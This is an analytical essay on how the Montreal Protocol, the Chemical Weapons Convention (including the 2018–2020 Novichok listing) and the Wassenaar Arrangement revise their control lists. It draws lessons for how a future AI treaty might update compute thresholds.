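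The main reason was that the protocol needed more members. China and India attended the London meeting but had not joined. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990), Mostafa Tolba, the head of the UN Environment Programme, pointed out that two of the industrializing countries still outside the protocol held over a third of humanity. If such countries built large CFC industries, they could undo the cuts made elsewhere. But a vote weighted by consumption gave them little say, because a country counts as developing under the protocol only if it consumes less than 0.3 kilograms a person each year.

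After the London meeting adopted the amendment, India's delegate said that the original text had discriminated against developing countries, that the new one met many of their concerns, and that she would recommend it to her government. China's delegate also said he would recommend ratification. The fund, part of the same package, may have mattered more to them than the voting rule.

Weighting votes by consumption would also have gradually given a veto to whichever party was slowest to phase out a chemical. Suppose four parties each consume 100 tonnes of it. Three cut to 10 tonnes, and the fourth does nothing. The fourth now accounts for 100 of the remaining 130 tonnes, or 77%, and can block every further cut. An AI treaty that weighted votes by training compute would similarly give a veto to the state that kept training the largest models.

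The double majority avoids this by counting states. If 100 developing countries and 50 others vote, a proposal needs 100 votes in total, including at least 51 from the first group and 26 from the second. The developing countries therefore cannot impose an adjustment on the rest by themselves, and 25 of the richer countries can block one.

An AI treaty would have to choose its own two groups. The obvious division is between states that host the most advanced developers and states that don't. If only the United States and China qualified for the first group, a majority of that group would require both of them, so each would have a veto. Drafters might accept this to get both countries to join.

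Changing the voting rule later also proved awkward, because the change was an amendment and bound only the parties that ratified it. The Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993) prints both versions, with the old wording in brackets because it still applied to parties that had not ratified. The London Amendment entered into force on 10 August 1992, and 65 parties had ratified it by the following July. If the parties had needed a vote on the adjustments they adopted in Copenhagen in November 1992, some would have been under the old voting rule and some under the new one. No one appears to have had to resolve such a conflict, but the possibility is a good reason to settle the voting rule in the original treaty.

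### Adjusting a listed chemical and adding a new one

Adjustments apply only to chemicals that the protocol already lists. To add or remove a chemical, the parties must follow Article 2(10) and use the amendment procedure in Article 9 of the parent convention. If they can't reach consensus, they can adopt an amendment by a two-thirds majority of the parties present and voting, without the separate majorities of developing and other countries that an adjustment needs. But each state then has to ratify the amendment.

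The 1987 text said that decisions on new chemicals would become effective once two-thirds of the parties voting had accepted them. This could have been read, at a stretch, to mean that ratification was unnecessary. The London Amendment deleted that sentence. The governments that gave developing countries more power over adjustments also ensured that a vote could not bind any party to controls on a new chemical.

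The London meeting offers the fairest comparison of the two routes because the parties adopted adjustments and an amendment there on the same day. The table also includes the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which extended the protocol to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), and the adjustments the parties adopted in Quito two years later.

| Change | Adopted | In force | Parties bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| London adjustments | 29 June 1990 | 7 March 1991 | All |
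| London Amendment | 29 June 1990 | 10 August 1992 | Those that ratified: 2 by April 1991, 65 by July 1993 |
| Kigali Amendment | 15 October 2016 | 1 January 2019 | Those that ratified: 176 of 198 by November 2026 |
| Quito adjustments | 9 November 2018 | 21 June 2019 | All |

The Quito adjustments took 224 days from adoption to entry into force, and the Kigali Amendment took 808, but these figures overstate the delay caused by ratification. *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), the Ozone Secretariat's tenth-anniversary note, explains that the required 20 ratifications had arrived more than a year before the amendment took effect. The parties had chosen 2019 as the earliest start. Negotiating the amendment had taken seven years, and a faster final step would not have shortened that. The amendment was also a much bigger decision than anything in the Quito adjustments, because it brought HFCs, which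 do not deplete the ozone layer, into the protocol. The parties included them because they are powerful greenhouse gases that industry was adopting in place of the chemicals the protocol had banned.

The main drawback of requiring ratification has been incomplete coverage. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported that 22 parties, including Algeria, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Libya and Sudan, have still not ratified the Kigali Amendment after ten years. An adjustment to the HFC schedule would not bind them, because they have no HFC duties to adjust. In practice, "binding on all parties" means binding on all parties that have accepted controls on the chemical in question. This gap does tend to close, since Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) counted 197 ratifications for every earlier amendment.

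Nitrous oxide may be the next test. It damages the ozone layer, but the protocol doesn't control it. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026), Lesotho withdrew a proposal that month merely to request further scientific and technical assessment of the gas, but may try again.

### Seven rounds of adjustments and no known vote

The parties have adopted adjustments at seven meetings, all of which appear in the Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol*. The halons in the table below are chemicals used to put out fires. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) are weaker ozone-depleting chemicals that industry first adopted as substitutes for CFCs. The dates apply to developed countries unless otherwise noted.

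| Year and place | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 1990, London | CFCs and halons to zero by 2000 |
| 1992, Copenhagen | Halons to zero by 1994; CFCs, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform by 1996 |
| 1995, Vienna | Methyl bromide to zero by 2010, and its ozone-depleting potential lowered; a slightly lower HCFC cap; HCFCs in developing countries frozen in 2016 and at zero by 2040 |
| 1997, Montreal | Methyl bromide to zero by 2005, and by 2015 in developing countries |
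| 1999, Beijing | An end to the extra production allowed for supplying developing countries, by 2010 for CFCs and halons and by 2015 for methyl bromide |
| 2007, Montreal | HCFC phase-out about ten years earlier in both groups |
| 2018, Quito | New exemptions for small uses of HCFCs |

Five of the seven rounds came in the protocol's first twelve years. The Ozone Secretariat reported none from the latest meeting, in Kigali in November 2026. Rounds have probably become rarer because the parties have already phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, and most of the old schedules leave little to tighten.

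The Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed by the Thirtieth Meeting of the Parties* shows that the last round loosened the rules, letting countries go on using small amounts of HCFCs to service fire equipment, make rocket engines and treat burns. The exemptions were sensible, but they show that Article 2(9) requires the same majority to raise a limit as to lower it. Drafters of an AI treaty may want a stricter rule for loosening, because setting a limit too high is usually the more dangerous mistake there. Many of the protocol's phase-outs also let the parties permit "essential" or "critical" uses by an ordinary decision, without any adjustment. In 2006 a US appeals court held that American courts could not enforce decisions of this kind.

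The parties have probably never used the vote in step 4, as there is no known vote on an adjustment. The report of the 1990 meeting records that the parties adopted that year's adjustments by consensus. The 2007 decision begins "The Parties agree", which also suggests consensus. The texts of the other rounds say only that the meeting "decides", which could mean either consensus or a vote.

The parties' recent behavior supports this. In November 2025, Czechia and Russia quarreled over a seat on the committee that reviews compliance, and the meeting ran past midnight. Instead of voting, the parties called an extraordinary meeting for the following July, and by then the regional group had agreed on Azerbaijan. The Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Sixth Extraordinary Meeting of the Parties* (2026) records that the parties elected Azerbaijan by acclamation, in a meeting that lasted less than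 an hour.

The possibility of a binding vote can influence a negotiation even if no vote is held. A government that expects to lose has a reason to bargain beforehand for money or a later date. It has less reason to do so under the amendment procedure, because it can lose the vote and then decline to ratify. The threat of a vote therefore probably helped, but the record can't show how much. The record also doesn't show what would happen if a majority outvoted a major power on something that power cared about, which an AI treaty would have to expect.

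### A small change and a large one

Methyl bromide is a pesticide that farmers use to fumigate soil. In 1995 the parties lowered its ozone-depleting potential from 0.7 to 0.6. The change takes up one line of *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*, which replaces one number in Annex E with another. Countries use this number to calculate their consumption:

calculated level = tonnes × ozone-depleting potential

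Suppose a country used 1,000 tonnes of methyl bromide in 1991, the base year for its limit. Under the old factor of 0.7, its calculated level was 700, and a 25% cut lowered that to 525, which allowed 750 tonnes. Under the new factor of 0.6, the level is 600 and the cut lowers it to 450, which also allows 750 tonnes. The correction improved the science without changing how much any country could use, because the factor applies to both the baseline and the limit, and methyl bromide is the only chemical in its annex.

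An AI threshold would not have this protection, because it would probably be an absolute number. Suppose a treaty requires a license above 10²⁵ operations, and a developer plans a run of 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations in an 8-bit format. If the technical body decides to count each 8-bit operation as half an operation, the total falls to 7 × 10²⁴ and the developer no longer needs a license. Drafters should therefore not assume that corrections to a counting rule need less scrutiny than changes to the threshold.

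The 2007 adjustment was far larger. Under the 1995 schedule, developing countries could increase their use of HCFCs without limit until the end of 2015 and stay at that level until the end of 2039, when they had to stop. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIX/6* sets out the replacement schedule. A developing country that averaged 1,000 tonnes in 2009 and 2010 had to freeze at that level in 2013, then cut to 900 tonnes by 2015, 650 by 2020 and 325 by 2025. From 2030 to 2040 it may use an average of 25 tonnes a year, for servicing old equipment. Developed countries had to cut their use by 75% by 2010 and end it by 2020, with a smaller allowance for servicing.

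This adjustment changed the plans of refrigeration and air-conditioning industries around the world, and no legislature had to ratify it. In return, the same decision promised developing countries "stable and sufficient" funding to cover their agreed extra costs. Some richer parties gave up little. EFCTC, a European industry body, noted that the adjustment would hardly affect EU countries, where the sale and use of newly made HCFCs was already due to end in 2010. The parties also scheduled later reviews, including one in 2025 of the servicing allowance for developing countries, and that July they agreed to keep the allowance.

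### What made adjustments work, and how much of it AI has

A few chemical companies, the largest of which was DuPont, made most of the world's CFCs, so governments knew whom to regulate under the protocol. Similarly, a handful of developers train the largest AI models, and they depend on chips from a few suppliers.

Trade rules also gave countries a strong reason to join the protocol and ratify its amendments. The protocol bans trade in controlled chemicals with states outside it, and for each chemical it treats a state that hasn't accepted the controls as an outsider. In November 2025 the parties suspended a member's trading rights for the first time, barring North Korea from trading HCFCs until it returns to its limits. An AI treaty could restrict trade in chips in much the same way, but the states that control the supply would have to be willing, and they could hardly use the restriction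 against themselves.

Substitutes made the protocol's limits on CFCs affordable. Companies that gave up CFCs could sell another refrigerant, often at a higher price. At the 1990 meeting, many developed countries reported that their national programs were already ahead of the protocol's schedule. A developer that gives up a more capable AI model has no equivalent product to sell, because customers are paying for the capability. Smaller or specialized models can replace it for some uses, but probably not for those that matter most in a race between companies or countries. This is the biggest difference between CFCs and AI, and it makes a binding vote on AI limits much harder for governments to accept.

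The protocol's Multilateral Fund pays the agreed extra costs of developing countries. In November 2026 the parties gave it $695 million for the next three years, including $335 million left over from earlier funding. Under the London Amendment, a developing country that cannot comply because the promised money or technology has not arrived may say so, and the others may not begin proceedings against it until the parties have considered its case. This gives the country some of the protection of an opt-out while keeping it bound by the rules. AI has no comparable fund, and one would help less because a limit would burden the United States and China most. A fund could still pay for inspections or for other countries' access to approved models.

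The parties also trust the experts who advise them. Three assessment panels cover the science of the ozone layer, the effects of its loss, and the technology and economics of replacing chemicals. The technology panel has over 150 volunteer experts, who write up to 18 reports a year. At the 2025 meeting, delegates often began a negotiation by questioning panel members, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin. The workload is a strain, though, and in November 2026 the parties cut back some of the technology panel's reports and meetings.

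The panels' authority rests partly on measurements that no government controls. Air samples show how much of a chemical is in the atmosphere, so scientists can detect emissions that countries don't report. In 2023, emissions of HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas, were between 9,600 and 13,300 tonnes higher than reports could explain. The science panel estimated that 30 to 50% of the excess came from eastern China. China replied by asking why other parties weren't investigating their own emissions, and the cause remains unclear. Measurements can reveal a problem, but even good ones don't settle a dispute between governments.

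Secret training runs leave no trace in the air, so inspectors would have to rely on chip records, electricity use and access to data centers, all of which a government can obstruct. The UN General Assembly agreed in 2025 to set up a scientific panel on AI, but no treaty bases a limit on its findings. Government institutes test advanced models, but they answer to their own governments. An AI treaty could formally create a panel fairly quickly, but that panel might have to recommend changes in its first year. The ozone panels had published assessments for years before the parties made their largest adjustments.

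The protocol lets parties adjust controls on listed substances by vote but requires an amendment to add new substances, and this distinction would also cause more trouble in an AI treaty. When the parties restricted CFCs, industry moved to HCFCs and then to HFCs. The parties needed one amendment to control HCFCs in 1992 and another to control HFCs in 2016. Each substitute took years to spread, so they had time to ratify. An AI developer can switch within months to a training method that the annex doesn't count. If an AI treaty copied Article 2(9), its parties could lower a compute threshold by vote, but they would need to ratify again to regulate anything other than compute.

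## Treating silence as consent under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention, unlike those to the Montreal Protocol, can add a new chemical to their treaty's lists without ratifying the change. If the convention's executive body recommends the change and no party objects within 90 days, it binds all the parties without their having to vote.

Governments signed the convention in 1993, and it has been in force since April 1997. Its 193 parties may not develop, make, stockpile or use chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries out inspections. The convention's Annex on Chemicals contains three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 has the strictest controls and covers the chemicals with the most military use and the least peaceful use, such as sarin, VX and mustard gas. Schedules 2 and 3 cover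 chemicals with more industrial uses.

The parties left the convention's three schedules of chemicals unchanged for 23 years. The only change so far, which took effect in June 2020, added the Novichok nerve agents and some related poisons to Schedule 1.

### The procedure in Article XV

The main text of the convention is very hard to amend. Under Article XV, a third of the parties must support holding an Amendment Conference. At the conference, a majority of all parties must vote for the amendment, and none may vote against it. Once every state that voted for the amendment has ratified it, it binds all parties, including those that abstained and never ratified.

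Paragraph 4 of the article provides an easier way to change the annexes. Every change to the Annex on Chemicals must be made this way, so nobody can delay a new listing by arguing that it requires an amendment. Changes to the other two annexes, on verification and confidentiality, qualify only if they are purely administrative or technical.

The paragraph also excludes some provisions altogether, mainly the rules for challenge inspections, in which one party can demand a short-notice inspection of a site on another's territory. It excludes two sections of the Confidentiality Annex as well, which cover the handling of secret information and the protection of sensitive sites during inspections. Governments evidently accepted that a list of chemicals could change without their signature, but did not accept this for the rules on what inspectors may see.

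Paragraph 5 sets out the procedure:

1. A party sends its proposal to the director-general, who heads the OPCW's staff and promptly forwards it to all the other parties.
2. Within 60 days of receiving the proposal, the director-general evaluates its consequences for the convention.
3. Within 90 days of receiving it, the Executive Council recommends that the parties adopt or reject it. The Council has 41 members, and 28 of them must agree.
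4. The parties have 90 days from receiving the recommendation to object. If none does, the recommendation stands, whether it was to adopt or to reject.
5. If any party objects, the Conference of the States Parties, in which every party has a seat, decides at its next session.
6. An approved change binds all parties 180 days after the director-general notifies them of the approval, unless the Council recommends or the Conference sets a different period.

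If nobody objects, the deadlines add up to:

90 days (Council) + 90 days (silence) + 180 days (notice) = 360 days

A Montreal Protocol adjustment takes about as long, so treating silence as consent in this way is no faster than voting. Its advantage is that an uncontroversial change never has to wait for a meeting of all the parties.

If a state objects, the Conference has to treat the proposal as a matter of substance. Under Article VIII of the convention, it then seeks consensus and, if a further 24 hours of talks fail, can decide by two-thirds of the parties present and voting. A state that objects alone can therefore delay a change but not veto it, and if it loses the vote it is bound like everyone else. Parties cannot opt out of the change, and the vote does not require a double majority like the Montreal Protocol's.

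The convention also includes guidelines for deciding which chemicals to list. Those for Schedule 1, reprinted in the OPCW's *Science For Diplomats Annex on Chemicals* (2019), start with whether anyone has developed, made, stockpiled or used the chemical as a weapon. A chemical with no such history may still belong on the list if it poses a high risk for another reason, such as having a structure close to that of a listed chemical and probably similar properties. The last consideration is whether the chemical has little or no peaceful use.

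In 2019, these guidelines gave the OPCW's staff a basis for objecting to a weak proposal from a powerful state. But the guidelines are part of the Annex on Chemicals, and the parties could loosen them through the same silence procedure that they are supposed to constrain, so an AI treaty should put its listing criteria in the main text.

The parties had used paragraph 5 twice before 2020, both times for small changes to the Verification Annex, according to the version history in the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*. The 1999 change exempted tiny medical shipments of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison on Schedule 1, from a 30-day notice rule. The 2005 change let states that joined late convert old weapons plants to peaceful use. Neither change tested the procedure in a dispute between major powers.

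### How the Novichok agents reached the list

Soviet chemists developed the Novichok agents during the Cold War. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist from the program, later published structures for them, but the agents remained off the Convention's schedules. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) gives the fullest account of what followed. Kelle, who worked at the OPCW at the time, writes that its Scientific Advisory Board looked into the agents in 2011 and found nothing to confirm the published claims.

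On 4 March 2018 attackers used one of the agents in Salisbury, England, against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter. Dawn Sturgess was exposed to it in nearby Amesbury that June and later died. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. A British public inquiry concluded in December 2025 that Russia was responsible for Sturgess's death.

Guatemala raised the possibility of using Article XV within a month of the attack. Two weeks later Russia itself recommended that the director-general draft a change to the schedules. But only a party can propose a change, and none did until October.

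| Date | Step | Days since first proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 16 October 2018 | The United States, Canada and the Netherlands propose adding two families of Novichok agents | 0 |
| 29 November 2018 | Russia proposes five additions of its own | 44 |
| 14 December 2018 | The director-general evaluates the joint proposal | 59 |
| 14 January 2019 | The Council recommends adopting the joint proposal | 90 |
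| 25 February 2019 | The Council rejects Russia's proposal | 132 |
| 9 April 2019 | Russia objects to the first recommendation and Burundi to the second | 175 |
| 24 September 2019 | The OPCW issues a modified Russian proposal | 343 |
| 27 November 2019 | The Conference adopts both proposals by consensus | 407 |
| 10 December 2019 | The director-general notifies all parties | 420 |
| 7 June 2020 | The changes take effect | 600 |

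The director-general and the Council barely met their deadlines. The Council reached its decision by consensus in January because Russia dissociated itself from it without opposing it. Twelve weeks later, Russia objected. A government's acquiescence in a small council is therefore a poor guide to whether it will stay silent afterwards.

Russia's own proposal failed in the Council because of one item. According to *OPCW Moves to Update Banned Chemicals List* (Sanders-Zakre, 2019), the OPCW's staff found that four of the five items met the guidelines but the fifth might not. A Canadian diplomat said Russia refused to remove it. The Russian embassy blamed "politicized causes" for the failure. Because Russia had submitted the five as a package, the Council rejected four acceptable items along with the doubtful one. An AI treaty could avoid this by requiring a separate decision on each item.

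As Burundi's objection shows, the silence rule also applies when the Council recommends rejecting a proposal. The rejection stands only if no party objects, so any one party can take the proposal to the full Conference. This protects states with few allies on the Council, but it also lets a single party prolong almost any dispute.

If nobody had objected to the joint proposal, it could have taken effect around 11 October 2019. The objection delayed it by about 240 days, nearly all of them spent waiting for the Conference's annual session. The four governments used that time to negotiate a list that Russia also supported. They probably also had in mind that the Conference could settle the matter by a vote. In June 2018 it had voted 82 to 24, over Russia's opposition, to let the OPCW identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria, so Russia knew it could be outvoted.

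The deadlines in Article XV, paragraph 5 also start only once a government makes a proposal, so they cannot shorten the wait before it. The first proposal came 226 days after the Salisbury attack, and the new list came 826 days after the attack. An AI treaty should therefore let its technical body make proposals itself, which the OPCW's staff could not do.

### What each side gave up

Russia gave up its fifth item and accepted the two broad families in the joint proposal, which include the agent used in Salisbury. The other three governments accepted two Russian items that their own proposal did not cover: another Novichok agent and a family of carbamates, nerve agents of a different chemical type that the United States had studied as weapons during the Cold War. So each side agreed to list something associated with its own past research.

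The two sides disagree less in the final texts than they did in public. The decision on the joint proposal, the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), mentions the poisonings in Salisbury and Amesbury without attributing blame. The decision on the Russian proposal, the OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), does not mention them. The word "Novichok" does not appear in the annex. Russia had wanted to merge the proposals into one amendment. The governments couldn't agree on a merged text, but the chair passed both decisions with a single stroke of the gavel, so neither side had to let the other go first.

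The annex to the Russian decision still words its first two items much more narrowly than the joint proposal does, although Costanzi Research, the website of the chemist Stefano Costanzi, reports that Russia replaced them with the proposal's wording. The difference had no legal effect, because the OPCW's staff placed Russia's narrower items under the broader families as examples when they combined the two decisions into four new entries.

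The bargain left gaps in the list. Costanzi points out that it includes the additional Russian Novichok agent but not the family that agent belongs to, and that it omits a further family described by Mirzayanov. He also wants the parties to assess the precursors, the chemicals used to make the agents.

One of these gaps mattered in August 2020, less than three months after the new entries took effect, when someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent. Laboratories working for the OPCW found a chemical that was on none of the schedules, although its structure combined features of several of the new entries. Kelle sees this as a limit of any list that has to put a general prohibition into practice.

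The parties don't appear to have tried to close the gaps since then. No proposal to change the schedules is known from 2025 or 2026. The Sussex Harvard Information Bank's *OPCW institutional documents*, a catalogue of the organization's papers, lists no title from mid-September to early November 2026 that refers to one. The politics have also become harder. CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported that in November 2025 the head of China's delegation said politicization and division were challenging the OPCW's tradition of deciding by consensus.

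### Why Canada gives a later date

The changes took effect for all parties on 7 June 2020. But the Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023) states that they came into force for Canada on 5 February 2021, and does not explain the difference.

The Canadian date most likely marks a step in domestic law. Article XV does not let a party choose its own date, and Canada is very unlikely to have been reluctant, since it was one of the three governments that proposed the first change. The OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) reminded governments that they would have to review their legislation and put the new entries into effect through their own constitutional processes. If so, the convention bound Canada from June 2020, and Canada brought its own law into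 line in February.

Tacit acceptance removes the need for ratification, but a government may still need a new statute or regulation before it can enforce the change against a company. If 40 parties to an AI treaty each took eight months to adopt one, a new compute threshold would bind states months before it bound most developers. The treaty can reduce the delay by requiring each party to pass a law that refers to the annex "as amended from time to time", so that the domestic rule changes with the annex. Some legislatures will dislike this. The US Senate, for example, consented to the convention in 1997 on the condition that the president inform it about proposed additions to the schedules.

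The convention set no deadline for declaring a laboratory that was already working with a chemical when the parties listed it, so the same guidance had to set one. The OPCW's staff chose 2 October 2020, when the next annual declarations were due, which gave such laboratories 117 days. The problem would be much bigger for AI, because every lowered threshold would cover models that developers had already trained and might already be selling. An update clause should set a deadline for their owners to declare them.

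### A ban that does not depend on the list

The 600 days did less harm than one might expect, because using a Novichok agent as a weapon was illegal throughout. Article II of the convention defines chemical weapons to include all toxic chemicals and their precursors, unless they are intended for a permitted purpose and their types and quantities fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. Because it depends on intended use, an unlisted chemical can be a chemical weapon just as a listed one can.

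Chlorine is the usual example. A waterworks may keep tonnes of it to disinfect drinking water, but the same gas becomes a chemical weapon when an army fills bombs with it. Chlorine is on none of the schedules. The test of quantity matters most for chemicals with few peaceful uses. A laboratory with a few grams of a nerve agent may well be testing antidotes, but that would not plausibly explain several tonnes.

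The schedules list the chemicals that governments must routinely declare and that inspectors routinely check. The OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) repeats the convention's statement that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". Once a chemical is on Schedule 1, a state may make it only at a few declared facilities. It must describe those facilities to the OPCW, admit inspectors, report every year on past and planned activities, and give notice of any transfer to another party.

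A listing also makes a chemical easier to detect. After 2020 the OPCW added data on some of the new agents to the reference database that its inspectors and laboratories use to identify samples. So the ban still applies to a chemical missing from the schedules, but the OPCW is less likely to discover a violation.

A dispute in 2026 has tested the catch-all. Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024. On 14 February 2026, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that samples from his body contained epibatidine, a poison found in South American frogs, and that poisoning was highly likely to have caused his death. Epibatidine is not on the schedules, whose only natural toxins are saxitoxin and ricin.

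Three days later Russia's representative said that Moscow had sent the OPCW a note rejecting the allegations, according to Meduza's *Russia categorically rejects Navalny poisoning allegations in formal note* (2026). Kyiv Post's *‘Absurd Insinuations’* reports that Moscow also argued in the note that the OPCW cannot consider the case because epibatidine falls outside the convention.

The argument is weak because Article II defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill or harm people through its action on life processes, whatever its origin. In March the British representative thanked the director-general for confirming that the convention covers epibatidine (Rampling, in *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, 2026). Even so, because epibatidine is not listed, Russia had something to dispute besides the evidence. It could not have made the same argument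 about a chemical on Schedule 1.

### What an AI treaty could copy

An AI treaty could divide its rules the same way. Its main text would ban any system with certain dangerous abilities, however the developer trained it. The compute threshold in its annex would determine only which training runs developers must declare and open to inspection.

Suppose the main text bans systems that can guide a non-expert through making a biological weapon, and the annex requires developers to declare training runs above 10²⁵ operations. A developer then finds a way to produce that ability with 3 × 10²⁴. The catch-all in the main text makes this run illegal from the start, whereas a treaty that banned only runs above the threshold would allow it until the parties lowered the number. Because the annex is out of date, inspectors have no routine reason to visit the developer, but a government that learns of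 the system from an employee, an accident or its own intelligence service can act immediately.

That gap could still become large. At the rate of progress that Scher and colleagues cite, the compute needed for a given ability would fall about sixfold in 600 days. A threshold that was right on the day of the proposal would be about six times as high as it should be when it took effect.

Separating the ban from the list should also make the list easier to change. Russia could agree to list the Novichok agents without conceding anything about the Salisbury attack, because listing them did not affect whether the attack was legal. If an AI treaty instead banned everything above a threshold, each revision of the threshold would change which companies had to stop, and governments would fight over it.

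The general purpose criterion transfers less well to AI. It depends on what people intend, which suits chemical weapons because a nerve agent does nothing until somebody uses it. An AI developer may intend to build a harmless research assistant and end up with a system that can design a pathogen or resist its operators' control. A ban based on purpose would cover misusing such a system but not building one by accident.

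The AI catch-all would therefore have to refer to what a system can do. Nobody can measure that before training, so the catch-all would mostly apply afterwards, as a duty to report the system, secure it and keep it out of use. Drafters could extend it to developers who had good reason to expect the ability before they started training. The convention's test of types and quantities could help here. A company that says it is training a translation program, but uses 10²⁵ operations and a large collection of virology data, should have to explain the mismatch.

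It would also be harder to prove that an AI model is dangerous. Independent laboratories confirmed the identity of the Salisbury chemical for the OPCW within six weeks of the attack, but testers can't yet show as reliably that a model would help a novice build a weapon. Governments argue over whether a frog poison is a toxic chemical, and they would argue much more over whether a model is dangerous. That is a good reason to keep the annex current even when the treaty also has a catch-all.

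Governments would probably also object more often to changes in an AI treaty's annexes. A chemical belongs on Schedule 1 partly because it has little or no peaceful use, so few companies lose money when the parties add one. Lowering a compute threshold would subject some of the world's most valuable companies to inspections, and under the convention's rule, an objection from any one of their governments could stop the silence procedure.

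Drafters could require objections from several parties, say five out of 40, before a proposal has to go to a conference. They could also require a special session within 60 days of an objection, instead of waiting for the annual meeting. In 2019 that deadline would have forced a decision by early June, more than three months before Russia submitted the version that everyone accepted. The Conference might then have had to vote, and the new list would have come sooner but possibly without Russia's support.

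## Updating lists by consensus in the Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that coordinate their controls on exports of arms and sensitive technology. They change their lists by consensus, so any one of them can block a change for as long as it objects. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a state that objects to a new entry can delay it but can still be outvoted. The Wassenaar lists are non-binding, so no legislature has to ratify a change before governments copy it into their own rules.

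The Arrangement is a close precedent for revising a compute threshold, because its lists include a limit on computer performance. The members changed that limit at least ten times between 2000 and 2021.

### Membership without a treaty

During the Cold War, 17 mostly Western states ran a committee called COCOM to keep sensitive technology from communist countries. It closed in March 1994, and in December 1995 negotiators agreed on its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement. In *General Debate Statement*, Molnár (2026), who heads the Arrangement's small secretariat in Vienna, counts 33 founding states. Russia, once COCOM's main target, was one of the founders.

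The Arrangement has a Munitions List, which covers 22 categories of military equipment, and a list of dual-use goods and technologies, which have both civilian and military uses. Listed items can still be exported, but only with a license, and each government decides which licenses to grant.

Members have made a political commitment to control everything on the lists and to adopt changes as soon as possible. *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the group as a voluntary association with no formal mechanism to enforce compliance.

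The members include the United States, Russia, Ukraine, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and every EU country except Cyprus. China is not a member. According to The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2026), people in China regard the Arrangement as hostile and humiliating, and it has driven the country's push for self-reliance in defense technology.

### One proposal from start to finish

Governments discuss proposed changes in an Experts Group, which makes recommendations to the plenary, the annual meeting of all members. The plenary usually meets in December, and a proposal that reaches consensus there goes onto the list.

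The best-documented example is the change to the formula for measuring computer performance. In 2004 the US Departments of Defense and Energy studied the old formula and found that it no longer separated specialized supercomputers from clusters of ordinary processors that anyone could buy. The United States proposed a new formula and a new limit at a Wassenaar meeting in April 2005, and the plenary agreed to both that December. American law then required the president to report to Congress 60 days before changing the limit. President Bush sent the report on 3 February 2006, and the change took effect on 24 April. These dates are from *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export control agency.

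The whole process took a year from the proposal, which was unusually quick and about as long as an adjustment takes under the Montreal Protocol. The United States has more often needed nine to fifteen months after the plenary just to change its own rules. The United Kingdom expected to adopt the December 2025 changes in early December 2026, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026). Until every government has adopted a change, exporters in different member states face different limits.

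Copying a list into national law also introduces mistakes. The United States raised its main computer limit several times but repeatedly failed to update an old figure elsewhere in its regulations that set the procedure for some license applications. In 2016 it raised the threshold for controlled batteries from 300 to 350 watt-hours per kilogram but failed to extend the looser control on weaker batteries to match. Batteries between the two figures fell under neither control until the Bureau of Industry and Security corrected the error in its *Wassenaar Arrangement 2017 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2018). A national law that refers directly to an annex avoids this kind of error.

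### How the computer limit kept up with hardware

The Arrangement first measured computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Since 2005 it has used weighted teraflops (WT), where one teraflop is a trillion floating-point operations per second. The formula counts only calculations on 64-bit numbers and gives more weight to vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers:

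performance in WT = 0.9 × vector teraflops + 0.3 × other teraflops

A computer that can perform 100 trillion of these operations a second therefore scores 90 WT if it uses vector processors and 30 WT if it doesn't. The members agreed on a limit of 70 WT in 2021, which puts only the vector machine on the list.

| Agreed | Old limit | New limit | In force in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | 6,500 MTOPS | 28,000 MTOPS | March 2002 |
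| December 2002 | 28,000 MTOPS | 190,000 MTOPS | December 2003 |
| December 2005 | 190,000 MTOPS | 0.75 WT | April 2006 |
| December 2009 and 2011 | 0.75 WT | 3 WT, in two steps | 2012 for the second step |
| December 2013 | 3 WT | 8 WT | August 2014 |
| December 2015 | 8 WT | 12.5 WT | September 2016 |
| December 2016 | 12.5 WT | 16 WT | September 2017 |
| December 2017 (probably) | 16 WT | 29 WT | October 2018 |
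| December 2021 | 29 WT | 70 WT | March 2023 |

The figures for 2000 and 2002 come from the Federal Register (2002) and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003). The earlier American limit was 260 MTOPS until 1998 and then 2,000 MTOPS.

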